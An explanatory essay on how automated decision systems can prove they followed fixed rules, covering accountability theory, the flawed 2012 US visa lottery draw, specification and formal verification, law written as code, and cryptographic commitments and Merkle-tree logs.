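# Verifiable procedural regularity: building algorithms that can prove they followed their rules

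## Deciding what has to be shown, and to whom

An automated decision system has verifiable procedural regularity if whoever runs it can prove that it decided every case under one set of rules, fixed beforehand and applied consistently. The idea draws on computer science and law, and the main proposals for achieving it date from about 2015. Governments and companies now use software to count votes, approve loans, and choose which tax returns to audit, which air travellers to search and which immigrants receive visas. Courts, regulators and legislatures developed their methods of oversight for human officials, who can be questioned about what they did and why, as a program cannot. The agency or company running the program also often has legitimate reasons to keep its rule and data secret. The proposals aim to provide good evidence of how the system made its decisions without revealing that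 information.

### Accountability as a relation

People use "accountability" for almost any virtue in government, so it needs a narrower definition before anyone can say what a proof would add to it. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), treats it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For an automated system, the actor is the decision-maker, meaning the agency or company that runs the system. The forum is an overseer, such as a court, regulator, auditor or legislature.

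For Bovens, accountability requires that the actor could face consequences, though these need not be fines or come from the forum itself. An ombudsman who can punish nobody may still expose waste that a parliament then acts on. But if nothing could ever happen to the actor, the actor is only handing out information. Bovens also does not count transparency as accountability, because an agency can put all its files online without anyone in particular having the job of reading them. Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022) apply this relational view to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*.

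Under this definition, mathematics cannot make a decision-maker accountable. A proof can improve the account the decision-maker gives, sometimes a great deal, but somebody still has to demand that account, judge it and be able to act on it.

### What procedural regularity requires

The standard definition comes from Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article whose seven authors include computer scientists and lawyers. Decisions have procedural regularity when they come from an announced set of rules, consistently applied in each case. The article lists four guarantees that technical tools can give:

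- The decision-maker used the same rule for every decision.
- The decision-maker specified the whole rule, and reliably recorded it, before it knew who the decision subjects (the people about whom the system decides) would be.
- Anyone who has the rule and the inputs of a case can reproduce the decision.
- If the rule calls for random numbers, no interested party controls them.

"Announced" is slightly misleading, because Kroll and colleagues let the decision-maker keep all or part of the rule secret. The decision-maker has to announce that it has settled on a rule, in a way that stops it from switching rules later. For instance, it can publish a commitment, a short value that fixes a secret file without revealing it.

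Requiring an early record of the rule is meant to prevent an agency from tailoring it to particular people. A tax office that wants to audit one person doesn't have to name them in its rule. Giving extra weight to filers with a certain postal code, gender and month of birth may be enough to single that person out, and the rule will still look general. The earlier the office has to fix its rule, the less it knows about the returns it will apply the rule to.

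Random numbers need their own guarantee because someone can use them to conceal cheating. Suppose a decision depends on a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100. Tails is still a legitimate result, so an official who wants tails can keep flipping until it turns up and report only the last flip. This would take hours with balls in a tumbler, but a computer can run through thousands or millions of outcomes in minutes.

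Kroll and colleagues derive the requirement of procedural regularity from procedural due process, which the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution protects. They cite *Marchant v. Pennsylvania Railroad* (1894), in which the Supreme Court found that a woman had received due process because general laws had determined her rights, rather than a law made specifically for her. They find the same principle in the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies act.

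The technical side grew out of Joshua Kroll's doctoral dissertation at Princeton, also called *Accountable Algorithms*, which he was due to defend on 21 August 2015 (Gotsis, 2015). In a talk of the same title, Kroll explains that programmers like to begin with a specification, a statement of what a system must do that is precise enough to test, and then enforce it. Legislators often cannot supply one, because a vague statute may be the only kind they can agree on, and people then dispute its meaning in court. Kroll therefore set out instead to produce evidence that would be useful in that dispute, however the court interpreted the law.

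Procedural regularity is a modest property. A lender that rejects everyone born on a Tuesday has it, provided the lender fixed that rule years ago and applies it without exception. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that applying a policy consistently does not make it a good one. They start with procedural regularity because the other questions depend on it. If nobody can establish which rule produced a decision, there is little point in arguing about whether the rule is fair.

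### Why publishing the code does not settle the matter

Kroll and colleagues' article is largely an argument against relying on the obvious alternative, which is to publish all the source code, inputs and results. When they wrote it, legal scholars had been calling for more transparency in automated processing for twenty years. Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosure is often unnecessary, because a decision-maker can prove by other means that it followed its rule. They also consider it often insufficient, because a reader can have all the code and still not know how a decision was made.

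Some reasons for secrecy are legitimate. If a tax office publishes the signs that it associates with evasion, evaders will remove those signs from their returns. Airport screening has the same weakness. Loan decisions draw on financial records that the lender may have no right to release, and the scoring formula may be a trade secret. A company with something to hide can also use these reasons as excuses, and lawmakers should decide how much weight they deserve. But the privacy problem, at least, would remain even if every decision-maker were honest.

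Even when source code is public, reading it is a poor way to find out what a program will do. The Heartbleed flaw, a common programming error that put most internet users at risk, sat in openly published code for two years before anyone noticed it, and the best commercial tools built to find that class of error missed it too. Rice's theorem also shows that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given nontrivial property. But an engineer who writes a particular program with later checking in mind can often prove what it does. The theorem is therefore a good reason to design systems so that others can review them, but only a weak argument against publishing code.

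Code is even less informative when the rule is a learned model, meaning a decision rule that machine learning computes from data, because the source code contains the learning method but not the rule. Many systems also change too fast for anyone to study. Search engines and spam filters are revised constantly, and some learning systems update themselves after every decision, so any disclosed version is immediately obsolete. A program may also behave differently depending on the time of day or the version of other software installed with it.

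Transparency fails more completely when a program uses randomness. Even if a lottery program is honest, short and public, running it again produces different winners, so nobody can confirm the first list by repeating the draw. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in a short summary of *Accountable Algorithms*, point out that the code cannot show whether the published winners came from a single run or from the one the operator preferred among many. An operator can easily cheat this way. If each entrant has a 1 in 150 chance, getting a particular friend to win takes about 150 runs on average.

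People may also suspect that the published rule was never the one in use. A traveller pulled aside by guards may have read the screening rule and still wonder whether an official acted on a whim. Kroll, writing for a London School of Economics blog in 2016, adds that showing the code to a court or regulator in confidence may leave sceptics just as unconvinced. The rule in use can differ from the published one even when nobody acts in bad faith. Many American jurisdictions require certified software in their voting machines, but Kroll and colleagues report that updated, uncertified versions have often ended up in use because of pressure to fix bugs or add features.

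### Testing from outside

An auditor can test a system as a black box, without examining its code, by feeding in cases and comparing the results. This method has worked well outside computing. In a study of car dealerships, the legal scholar Ian Ayres sent out testers who all bargained in the same way, and found that women and minorities were offered worse prices than white men. Publishing the dealers' bargaining procedure would not have revealed this disparity.

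Black-box testing is the weakest method available, though, for establishing that a decision-maker followed one rule. Auditors see results only for the cases they try. A form with thirty yes-or-no questions has more than a billion possible answers, so a million tests would cover less than a tenth of one percent of them, and the system might treat an untested case very differently from similar cases that were tested. The results also do not show why the system behaved as it did. Kroll and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing a user's gender changed the job advertisements that the user saw. The experimenters could show that one change caused the other, but they could not identify the mechanism or say whether the finding would hold beyond their data.

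A dishonest developer can also program a system to detect a test and behave differently during it, as Volkswagen did with its engine software for emissions tests.

Still, outside testing looks at outcomes, where discrimination becomes visible. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replied to the article that technical tools alone will not prevent discriminatory results, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. That is a reason to keep testing systems even when their operators can prove that they followed their rules.

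### The visa lottery for 2012

Kroll and colleagues' main example is the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which offers permanent residence to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. A statute requires the State Department to issue these visas, about 50,000 a year, "strictly in a random order". The department draws about 100,000 winners because roughly half never receive a visa. Its regulations require it to number the entries within each region, have a computer put the numbers in random order, and take winners from the top of each list.

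Entries for fiscal year 2012 opened on 5 October 2010, for thirty days. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) reports that in November 2010 the managers of the department's consular technology office dropped the commercial statistics program that had shuffled entries without trouble for years, and asked a contractor to write a new one. According to the review, the contractor tested only whether each region got the right number of winners and whether the total was correct, so nobody checked whether the order was random. The same contractor wrote, tested and ran the program, and the office's own independent verification team had no part in it. A second contractor, which maintained the old program, was still preparing to run it and learned of the replacement only when the time came for the draw.

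The new program skipped the shuffle. As the D.C. Circuit explained in *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), it took entries in the order the database had stored them, which was very nearly the order of arrival. As a result, 98 percent of the winners had applied on the first two days. The other 2 percent won because the database sometimes left gaps on the hard drives when entries came in quickly and later filled them with newer entries.

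The State Department posted the results on 1 May 2011. Outsiders caught the error the next day, when someone in Ukraine remarked on an immigration forum that all the winners seemed to have applied on 5 or 6 October. The department closed the results page on 5 May and announced on 13 May that the results were void. It told entrants in its *Important Notice Regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* that the results "did not represent a fair, random selection".

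The number of people affected depends on who is counted. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2011) records that 22,316 people had looked up their entry and learned that they had won. Some had already quit jobs, sold land or married so that a partner could come too. Another 78,000 or so had been on the winning list and never found out. The largest group was everyone who had applied after the second day and had almost no chance of winning. Its size is unclear, since the District Court put total entries at over 19 million and the D.C. Circuit at almost 15 million. IEEE Spectrum's *US Diversity Visa Lottery Programming Problem*, using a figure of 14.7 million, described these entrants as happy about the glitch, since the second draw gave them a real chance.

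The lottery did surprisingly well on consistency, one of the four guarantees, because the broken program applied the same rule to everybody. But the rule was wrong, and entrants could find that out only by comparing notes with strangers online.

Nothing guaranteed that the rule was fixed in advance. Congress and the department had settled the legal rule long before, but the managers chose the program that would carry it out when the entry period was ending or already over. For months, two contractors were each preparing a different program for the same draw, and no public record committed the department to either program.

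The draw also could not be reproduced. Kroll and colleagues say that the software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run could never match the first. They cite the Inspector General's review for this, but the review covers the coding error and the missing tests, not how the program drew its numbers. Outsiders could not have repeated the draw anyway, because they would have needed the entries, which were private. The lack of a replay mattered in court, where the winners who sued argued that the official explanation could not account for some of the winning entries from 6 October. The D.C. Circuit dismissed this as "little more than guesswork" and relied on two sworn declarations from the former head of the technology office. The judges were probably right, but they had to take an official's word for something that a rerun could have settled.

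The result depended on when people applied, which they chose themselves, and not on any random input beyond anyone's control. The courts found no sign that anyone had exploited this, but anyone who knew of the fault could have told a friend to apply early.

A proof of procedural regularity would not, on its own, have prevented the whole affair. If the department had registered the faulty program in advance and then proved that it ran exactly that program on exactly those entries, the proof would have been valid and the winners would still have been the people who applied first. Somebody also has to check the program against the law, and the law may first need to be made more precise. The plaintiffs argued that a list produced by an accidental error is random because nobody intended it, and the District Court had to spend several pages explaining that "random" in this statute means an equal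 chance for every entry.

### Who needs convincing

Evidence that satisfies a judge may be useless to an applicant in another country. Applicants to the US visa lottery have long suspected it of favouring friends of the US government, and winners can face reprisals at home from people who take a win as proof of collaboration. To protect winners, the evidence that the draw was fair has to convince even people who never entered it.

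Decision subjects make poor auditors. Most lack the expertise, and Kroll and colleagues observe that people who check only their own cases have no reason to report errors in their favour and cannot detect discrimination, which shows up only across many cases. The public and the overseers therefore need evidence too, but neither needs full disclosure. Much of the reduction in disclosure comes from zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The table divides the evidence among these groups along the lines Kroll and colleagues propose.

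| Who needs convincing | Of what | What they may see |
|---|---|---|
| Decision subject | The same rule decided this case as decided everyone else's, and nobody singled the person out | The person's own data and result, with a proof that ties them to the registered rule; other people's data never, and the rule only if it is public |
| Public | One rule, fixed in advance, produced all the decisions | Published commitments and proofs; the rule and results only where secrecy and privacy allow |
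| Regulator or auditor | The registered rule is the approved one and does what the law requires | The source code, in confidence; proofs in place of sensitive personal records |
| Court | The decision-maker followed the rule in the disputed case, and the rule was lawful | By order, the rule, inputs and results themselves, under protective conditions if necessary, checked against the published commitments |

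## Writing the rule so that it can be tested

Before a decision-maker can prove that it followed a rule, someone has to turn the rule into a specification. Programmers usually build one out of invariants, which are properties that must hold on every run of the program. Suppose a benefits office pays nothing to households above an income limit. The invariant is that, for every possible application, if the income is above the limit, the payment is zero. To write this invariant, somebody has to decide whose income counts and over what period, which the original rule may have left open.

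A specification can still leave out the property that matters most. In the 2012 visa lottery, the contractor tested the regional numbers and the overall total. Both tests checked sensible invariants, and the faulty program passed them.

### Reading, testing and proving

An engineer can check an invariant by reading the code, running it, or proving mathematically that no run can break the invariant.

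Reading a program's code can show what data it takes in and where it treats cases differently. But this requires an expert with access to the code, and experts miss things, especially things that somebody has hidden. Kroll and colleagues mention an annual contest in which programmers write code that looks innocent but miscounts votes or skims money from payments. They also cite a line of Juniper network security devices that contained a back door, a hidden change that makes a program misbehave on special inputs. The back door went unnoticed for years despite expert review.

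Testing shows what the program does in the cases someone tries. It takes little effort, and programmers can repeat tests automatically after every change. They can also put assertions into the code, which are conditions that stop the program if they are false. Lottery software might stop, for instance, if the same entry appeared twice on the list of winners. Tests reveal more when the tester can also read the code. If the code shows that the program treats all incomes below the limit alike, one test covers all of them.

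Formal verification uses logic to prove that an invariant holds on every possible run, so no one has to test for it. For a small enough system, a tool can try every input. For larger ones, engineers write a proof that a computer checks step by step. Researchers have verified an entire operating system kernel this way, and Airbus has used verification on its avionics software. In 2017 Kroll and colleagues still described full verification as an expensive job for specialists. Weaker guarantees cost much less, because some programming languages make whole classes of mistakes impossible, including the one behind the Heartbleed flaw.

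How much assurance a system needs depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Kroll and colleagues describe a radiation therapy machine that was approved based on its manufacturer's claims. A subtle software bug let it give unsafe doses, which caused six accidents and three deaths.

### Why no program can check every program

Because of Rice's theorem, an overseer cannot have software that reliably checks every decision program for a given invariant. The theorem follows from Alan Turing's proof in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Anyone who had such an algorithm could use it to write a program that does the opposite of whatever the algorithm predicts for that program, which is a contradiction.

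Suppose a checker could always determine whether a lottery program ever favours early applicants. We could attach any program P to the front of a lottery program that does favour them, so that the draw starts only when P has finished. The combined program would favour early applicants if P finishes, but not if P runs forever. The checker could therefore determine whether P finishes, which Turing showed no algorithm can do for every P.

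The theorem only rules out a checker that handles every program and never makes a mistake. An overseer can instead use a checker that sometimes returns "unknown", and refuse to approve any program that gets this result. The decision-maker then has to write a program that is easy to analyse, which is usually possible; a lottery, for example, doesn't need code that might run forever.

The decision-maker can also supply the proof itself. Finding a proof may take months of ingenuity, but a small program can check one mechanically. The computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee used this difference in 1996 when they introduced proof-carrying code. The recipient states the invariants it requires, and the supplier sends the program with a proof that the program satisfies them. Before running the program, the recipient's computer works out from the program and the invariants which logical statement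 needs proving, and checks that the proof establishes it. If someone has altered the program so that it breaks an invariant, no valid proof exists and the check fails. The recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier, but it must have the code. An agency could therefore use this method with a contractor or a regulator, but not with the public if the rule is secret.

### From equal chances to a test and a proof

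The State Department promised entrants in the 2012 visa lottery an equal chance of selection within each region, regardless of when they applied. For a region with *N* eligible entries and *n* places, the obvious mathematical specification is that every entry is selected with probability *n*/*N*.

Even this short formula needs a definition of an entry. The State Department's *DV 2012 Selected Entrants* gives 14,768,658 qualified entries, or 19,672,268 with family members included, which probably explains why the two courts in the case gave such different totals. The formula also has to account for the rule that people born in any one country can receive at most seven percent of the visas. If a single country supplies most of a region's entries, the cap reduces its entrants' chances, and the promise cannot be literally true. A specification would have to say "equal chance within each region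 and country", or explain how the cap changes the odds. The example below assumes a region where the cap has no effect.

The formula is also too weak. A program could arrange the entries in a circle by time of arrival, pick a random starting point and take the next *n* entries. Every entry would have the same chance of winning, but relatives who applied together would nearly always win or lose together. The Inspector General reported that the faulty 2012 program selected several members of the same families. Order matters too, because the department considers winners for visas in order of rank, as the D.C. Circuit noted. The specification should therefore require that all *N*! possible orderings of the entries (*N* × (*N* − 1) × … × 1) be equally likely. Each entry is then equally likely to land in any of the *N* positions, *n* of which win, so all entries have the same chance of winning.

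Suppose the region receives 100,000 entries on each of 30 days and has 20,000 places, so that each entry has a 1 in 150 chance, about the real odds in 2012. A fair draw should produce about 667 winners from each day. For each day, a chi-squared test squares the difference between the actual and expected number of winners and divides the result by the expected number. It then adds up the results for all 30 days. A fair draw gives a total above 42.6 only five percent of the time. The District Court pointed to a Mississippi regulation that requires a test of this kind for gambling machines, at the same 95 percent level.

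If 98 percent of the winners come from the first two days, as happened in 2012, the total is about 268,000. Anyone who had checked the application dates of five winners before the results went online would almost certainly have caught the error without the full calculation. In a fair draw, the probability that all five applied in the first two days is (1/15)⁵, or 1 in 759,375.

Smaller faults are harder to detect. Suppose a bug makes each entry from the first day slightly more likely to win than an entry from any other day. The tester counts the winners from that day and reports a fault if the count is below 617 or above 716. About five percent of fair draws fall outside those limits. The table gives the probability that the test detects the fault (its power) for one trial draw and for 100 trial draws with the counts added together and the limits adjusted to match.

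| Advantage of first-day entries | Expected first-day winners in one draw | Power with one draw | Power with 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 673 | 6% | 72% |
| 5% | 699 | 25% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 731 | 71% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 795 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

A test on a single draw will usually miss a 5 percent advantage, and it is hardly better than chance at detecting a 1 percent one. Detecting an advantage a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many draws. A computer can run that many, so small biases by date are manageable.

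The more serious limitation is that this test checks only dates. It would miss a program that always picks one particular person, because that adds only one winner to one day's count. A tester who suspected this could run the program several times on the same entries and look for anyone who kept winning. In a fair system, the probability that any of the three million entries would win five draws in a row is about 1 in 25,000. But testing normally happens before the real entries arrive, when the favoured person has not yet applied. The program could also be written to draw winners fairly until the date of the real draw.

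A proof covers those cases as well. For example, a standard way of shuffling a list starts at the last position, *N*, picks a random whole number from 1 to *N*, and swaps the entry there with the entry in the position picked. It then moves to position *N* − 1, picks a random number from 1 to *N* − 1, swaps again, and continues down to position 2. There are *N* × (*N* − 1) × … × 2 = *N*! possible sequences of picks, and each one leads to a different ordering. If all the sequences are equally likely, all the orderings are too, which is what the specification requires.

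This is worth proving because a plausible mistake can go unnoticed. Suppose the programmer goes through every position but picks a number from 1 to *N* each time. With three entries, there are 27 equally likely sequences of picks and only six orderings. Since 27 is not divisible by six, the orderings cannot be equally likely. Three have probability 4/27 and three have probability 5/27. The code looks reasonable and its results look shuffled, but an attempt to prove that it meets the specification fails.

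The engineer would also prove that every entry appears exactly once in the shuffled list and that the program never uses names or dates to order it. These proofs cover future applicants and every possible date. They assume that the random numbers are fair, and they apply only to the program the engineer analyzed, so the department would still have to show where its random numbers came from and that it ran that program.

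### Law written as code

The lottery statute needed interpreting before anyone could program it, but some laws already describe a calculation. Tax and benefit laws mostly set out how to calculate an amount of money from the facts of a case. Researchers have been writing laws as programs since at least 1986, when Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London turned parts of the British Nationality Act into logical rules that a computer could run.

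One difficulty is that statutes and programs order their rules differently. Section 121 of the US tax code lets people exclude the profit from selling their home from their taxable income if they owned and lived in the home for two of the previous five years. Later paragraphs limit the exclusion to $250,000, raise that limit to $500,000 for some married couples, and deny the exclusion to anyone who used it in the previous two years. A programmer would normally handle these special cases first, but then the code no longer follows the order of the statute, so a lawyer has trouble checking it.

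*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language in which code follows the order of the law. Programmers and lawyers work together to place the code for each paragraph next to its text. The language is based on default logic, in which a conclusion holds if its conditions are met and no exception applies. If two provisions give different definitions for the same case and neither takes priority, the program reports an error and points to both. Running such a case therefore reveals a contradiction that could otherwise stay hidden until a dispute.

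The work is slow. Four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers covered about 15 percent of Section 121, because the group considered every situation that could arise. Merigoux and colleagues conclude that a small team could formalize the entire US tax code in a few years. That is a bold projection from part of one section, although a lawyer on the project considered that section one of the hardest.

They also formalized the whole French family benefits calculation, which draws on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. Their results matched those of the government's online simulator, but when they read the simulator's source code, they discovered that it ignored an exemption from the income cap for single-child families in overseas territories. The simulator's maintainers corrected the error. The test cases had missed the exemption, but the reviewers had a second,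 independent version of the rule to compare the code against.

Gaps in the law are harder to deal with than errors in the code, because there may be no right answer to restore. Many laws don't specify, for example, whether a deadline one month after 31 January falls at the end of February or on 1 March. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes an addition to Catala that analyses a program and tries to prove that its result is the same however dates are rounded. If the analysis shows that rounding matters, lawyers know they have to choose how to round. This seems a better use of verification than picking a convention without disclosing it.

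Without such tools, programmers make these choices themselves. *Rules, Computation and Politics* examines French housing benefits. The study had no access to the official code, so it relied on a new implementation and on interviews with the ministry staff who draft the law. It identifies small, unnoticed choices that developers make when translating the law, and classifies them as imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". It also found that nobody had an overview of the whole area of law, and that the administration treated errors in published legal texts as normal. American statutes have similar defects. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026) cites a provision that no program could comply with, which the Utah Supreme Court found "entirely inoperable" because its commands contradicted each other.

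Putting the law beside the code does not guarantee that a lawyer will catch mistakes, either. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 French law students with no programming experience part of Section 121 written in Catala, with one comparison in the code reversed. After a short explanation, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law. Only two of them spotted the reversal, so the other five were willing to certify incorrect code. The researchers still found the results very encouraging for beginners.

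### What AI has made cheaper

AI tools have sharply reduced the work of writing formal proofs. Rahul Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a 2026 project at the cryptography company Succinct, which had about thirty pages of new mathematical arguments that had not been peer-reviewed. The company used Anthropic's Claude models to rewrite the main theorems and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Dalal writes that even experts often need ten times as long to formalize a proof as to write it by hand, but that with Claude the human work took only one to two times as long as writing the paper. The process also exposed an error in the paper, which had claimed a slightly stronger secrecy guarantee than one of its protocols provides.

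The figures come from one project, and cryptographers define their goals far more exactly than legislators do, but the division of work is still informative. Claude wrote the proofs largely on its own, since Lean automatically rejects faulty proofs. People spent most of their time on the definitions and the statements to be proved, because Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Claude sometimes defined attackers that were too weak, which made a system look safer than it was. It also changed the order of "for every" and "there exists". In a lottery, "for every entrant there is a draw in which that entrant wins" is a reasonable requirement, while "there is a draw in which every entrant wins" is absurd, yet the two look almost the same in formal notation. Dalal recommends that people write the definitions by hand and leave only the proofs to the model.

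AI can also help draft specifications. Chaudhri and colleagues report that language models can now produce candidate rules and decision trees from statutes and have become much more reliable at extracting structure from complex regulations. But the researchers still treat the natural-language text as the authority and the code as a supporting tool, and they recommend executable rules mainly where requirements are well specified and measurable. As proofs become easier to produce, agreeing on what to prove will make up a larger share of the work of verification.

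### Laws that are vague on purpose

Verification can show that code matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the law, which often has no single precise meaning. Kroll and colleagues note that legislators may struggle to agree on exact wording, want a law to cover situations they haven't foreseen, or not know the best solution and prefer to let others experiment. A programmer cannot wait for a court to work out the details, because the code has to do something in every case, and it will apply the same reading to everyone.

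Kroll and colleagues therefore advise computer scientists to build systems that both comply with whatever specification exists and can be reviewed, so that a court can later establish which rule a system applied and decide whether that rule was lawful. They also ask lawmakers to leave fewer decisions to programmers, who rarely have expertise in the policy and do not answer to voters. An agency could publish guidance for developers, or a statute could set a few precise requirements within a broad standard. Software could also come with an expiry date, so that somebody has to reconsider the interpretation of the law built into it.

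The advice holds up fairly well in the lottery case. Congress had required a "random order" without defining it, and the District Court defined the term only after the draw had gone wrong. If the department had kept the program, the entries and the random numbers in a form that allowed a replay, an expert could have tested the draw against the court's definition, even though no one knew in advance what it would be.

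Reviewability has become more important since Kroll and colleagues wrote. They noted that courts often deferred to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, under a doctrine from the 1984 *Chevron* case. The Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now interpret statutes themselves. A court is therefore more likely to impose a different reading from the one an agency has built into its software.

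But a system can only be reviewed on the evidence it keeps, and somebody has to choose that evidence in advance, possibly the same people whose decisions are later questioned. Kroll and colleagues concede that overseers may be unable to check a property if designers did not plan for it to be checked. Suppose a court ruled that members of one family should not have linked chances of winning. If the department had never recorded who was related to whom, replaying the draw would not show whether it had complied. Keeping every input solves much of this problem, but facts that nobody collected are lost. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) argues that when officials must use a piece of software, its design affects what enters the record that courts later rely on.

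Review also comes late and depends on somebody complaining. The lottery results were so lopsided that entrants noticed within a day, but a family that loses a small benefit because of a misread exception may never suspect an error, and a lawsuit would cost more than the benefit is worth. Checking the specification before the system goes into use protects people from such errors better than any record kept for a court. Where the law is unsettled, the record is the best available protection, provided nobody can alter it after the dispute begins.

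## Committing to the rule and keeping a log that cannot be quietly rewritten

A record is of little use in a dispute if the agency that keeps it can revise it after a complaint arrives. With paper records, people usually guarded against this by leaving a sealed copy with someone both sides trusted. Cryptography can do the same job without the trusted person, and most of the methods rely on hash functions.

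### Sealing a file

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used US government standard, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same value, but changing a single comma gives a value that looks unrelated. There are more possible files than 256-bit values, so some files must share a hash. Such a pair is called a collision, and a hash function is secure only if nobody can find one. The general method for finding a collision in SHA-256 is to hash about 2¹²⁸ files and look for a match, which would take a machine computing a trillion hashes a second around ten billion billion years. Working backwards from a hash to an unknown file should be at least as hard, provided the file is hard to guess.

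To commit to a file *m*, the decision-maker picks a secret random value *r*, also 32 bytes long, and publishes

Com(*m*; *r*) = H(*r* ‖ *m*),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two end to end. To open the commitment later, the decision-maker reveals *m* and *r*, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, give the two properties that a commitment needs. It is hiding if it reveals nothing about *m*, and binding if nobody can open it to a different value. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a sealed envelope, except that people can copy and publish it freely and nobody has to guard it.

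Without the random value, a commitment often fails to hide its contents. Suppose a benefits office publishes the bare hash H(*m*) of each applicant's nine-digit identity number. There are only one billion such numbers, so anyone can hash them all and see which results match. A laptop that computes ten million hashes a second would identify every applicant in a single 100-second pass. This works even if the hash function has no flaws, because there are so few possible inputs. A bare hash of the decision itself is even easier to reverse, because the only values to try are "approved" and "refused".

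Once the office adds *r*, an attacker must also guess *r* from 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. Each record needs its own *r*, because opening one applicant's record in court would otherwise reveal the value that protects everyone else's.

### What to seal, when and where

Kroll and colleagues propose that the decision-maker commit to its rule before the system goes into use, and to the inputs and output of each decision when it makes that decision. The rule consists of the source code and anything else that could change a result, such as settings and the versions of other installed software. If the program reads the clock, the decision-maker must record the time as an input. For a learned model, the commitment must also cover the numbers that training produced.

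A commitment needs a date that the decision-maker can't fake. Kroll and colleagues suggest printing the commitment in a newspaper or in the *Federal Register*, the US government's daily journal. A SHA-256 value is 64 characters in hexadecimal, so it would fit in a classified advertisement.

In the 2012 visa lottery, the State Department could have published a commitment to its program before entries opened on 5 October 2010. After entries closed, and before anyone chose the random numbers, it could have published a commitment to the list of entries, so that nobody could secretly add a name later. After the draw, it could have published a commitment to the ordered list of winners. The managers could still have switched to the faulty program in November, but they would have had to publish a new commitment after entries had started arriving. That would at least have given the contractor still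 preparing the old program a chance to notice the switch.

A decision-maker can still cheat easily by publishing ten commitments to ten different rules and later opening whichever one suits it. Since commitments hide their contents, nobody can tell that the ten rules differ. The law therefore has to name one place of publication and allow only one registered rule at a time for each kind of decision. Every decision should cite the registered commitment, so that anyone can check that they all cite the same one. The decision-maker has to reuse that exact value, because committing to the same rule again with a new *r* would produce a different one.

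### From a chain to a tree

An office that makes thousands of decisions a day, too many to print a notice for each, can record them in a log and publish one short value that commits the office to the log's entire contents.

The simplest construction is a hash chain. If the entries are *e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃ and so on, the office computes

*h*₁ = H(*e*₁), *h*₂ = H(*h*₁ ‖ *e*₂), *h*₃ = H(*h*₂ ‖ *e*₃),

and publishes the latest value every evening. If somebody later alters or deletes *e*₂, then *h*₂ changes, which changes *h*₃ and every value after it, and the chain no longer ends in the published value.

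The chain alone does not protect the log, because whoever controls the server can alter an old entry and quickly recompute all the later values to produce a valid chain. Outsiders can detect the change only by comparing the new chain with values they already hold. An official can therefore still rewrite the morning's entries undetected until that evening's values are published.

A chain is also clumsy for an applicant who wants to check one entry. To prove that the first of a million entries belongs to the chain, the office must hand over all the entries after it, about 32 megabytes even if each is only a 32-byte commitment. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented in the late 1970s, reduces this enormously. With eight entries, the office builds it as follows:

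1. Hash each entry separately, giving *a*₁ to *a*₈.
2. Hash the results in neighbouring pairs: *b*₁ = H(*a*₁ ‖ *a*₂), and so on up to *b*₄ = H(*a*₇ ‖ *a*₈).
3. Pair those up too: *c*₁ = H(*b*₁ ‖ *b*₂) and *c*₂ = H(*b*₃ ‖ *b*₄).
4. Compute the root, R = H(*c*₁ ‖ *c*₂), and publish it.

Suppose the applicant behind the third entry wants proof that the entry is in the log. The office sends *a*₄, *b*₁ and *c*₂. The applicant hashes the third entry to get *a*₃, combines *a*₃ with *a*₄ to get *b*₂, combines *b*₁ with *b*₂ to get *c*₁, and combines *c*₁ with *c*₂. If the result equals the published root, the entry is in the log. To fool the applicant, the office would have to find a collision.

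A proof for a log of eight entries needs three hashes, and each doubling of the log adds only one more. A proof for a log of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries therefore needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. With the 14,768,658 qualified entries in the 2012 lottery, each proof would have needed 24 hashes, so the State Department could have given every entrant a 768-byte proof.

The proof for the third entry includes *a*₄, the hash of the fourth applicant's entry. If the entries were bare identity numbers, the third applicant could work out the fourth applicant's number in under two minutes. The entries should therefore be commitments, each with its own *r*. Practical systems also put one marker byte in front of each entry and a different one in front of each pair of hashes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

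### Showing everyone the same log

Outsiders also need to know that today's log contains yesterday's, with nothing removed or changed. Say the log had six entries on Monday and eight on Tuesday. Monday's root was H(*c*₁ ‖ *b*₃), because the third pair had no partner yet. The office sends a consistency proof made up of *c*₁, *b*₃ and *b*₄. An auditor computes Monday's root from *c*₁ and *b*₃, then *c*₂ from *b*₃ and *b*₄, and finally Tuesday's root from *c*₁ and *c*₂. If both roots match the published ones, the first six entries are the same in both logs and in the same order. For a log of a million entries, the proof contains at most 21 hashes.

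But a dishonest office could keep two logs, showing the auditor one that records an application as refused and the applicant another that records it as approved. The office would only add entries to each log, so both would pass every consistency proof. The auditor and the applicant would discover the deception only if they compared roots.

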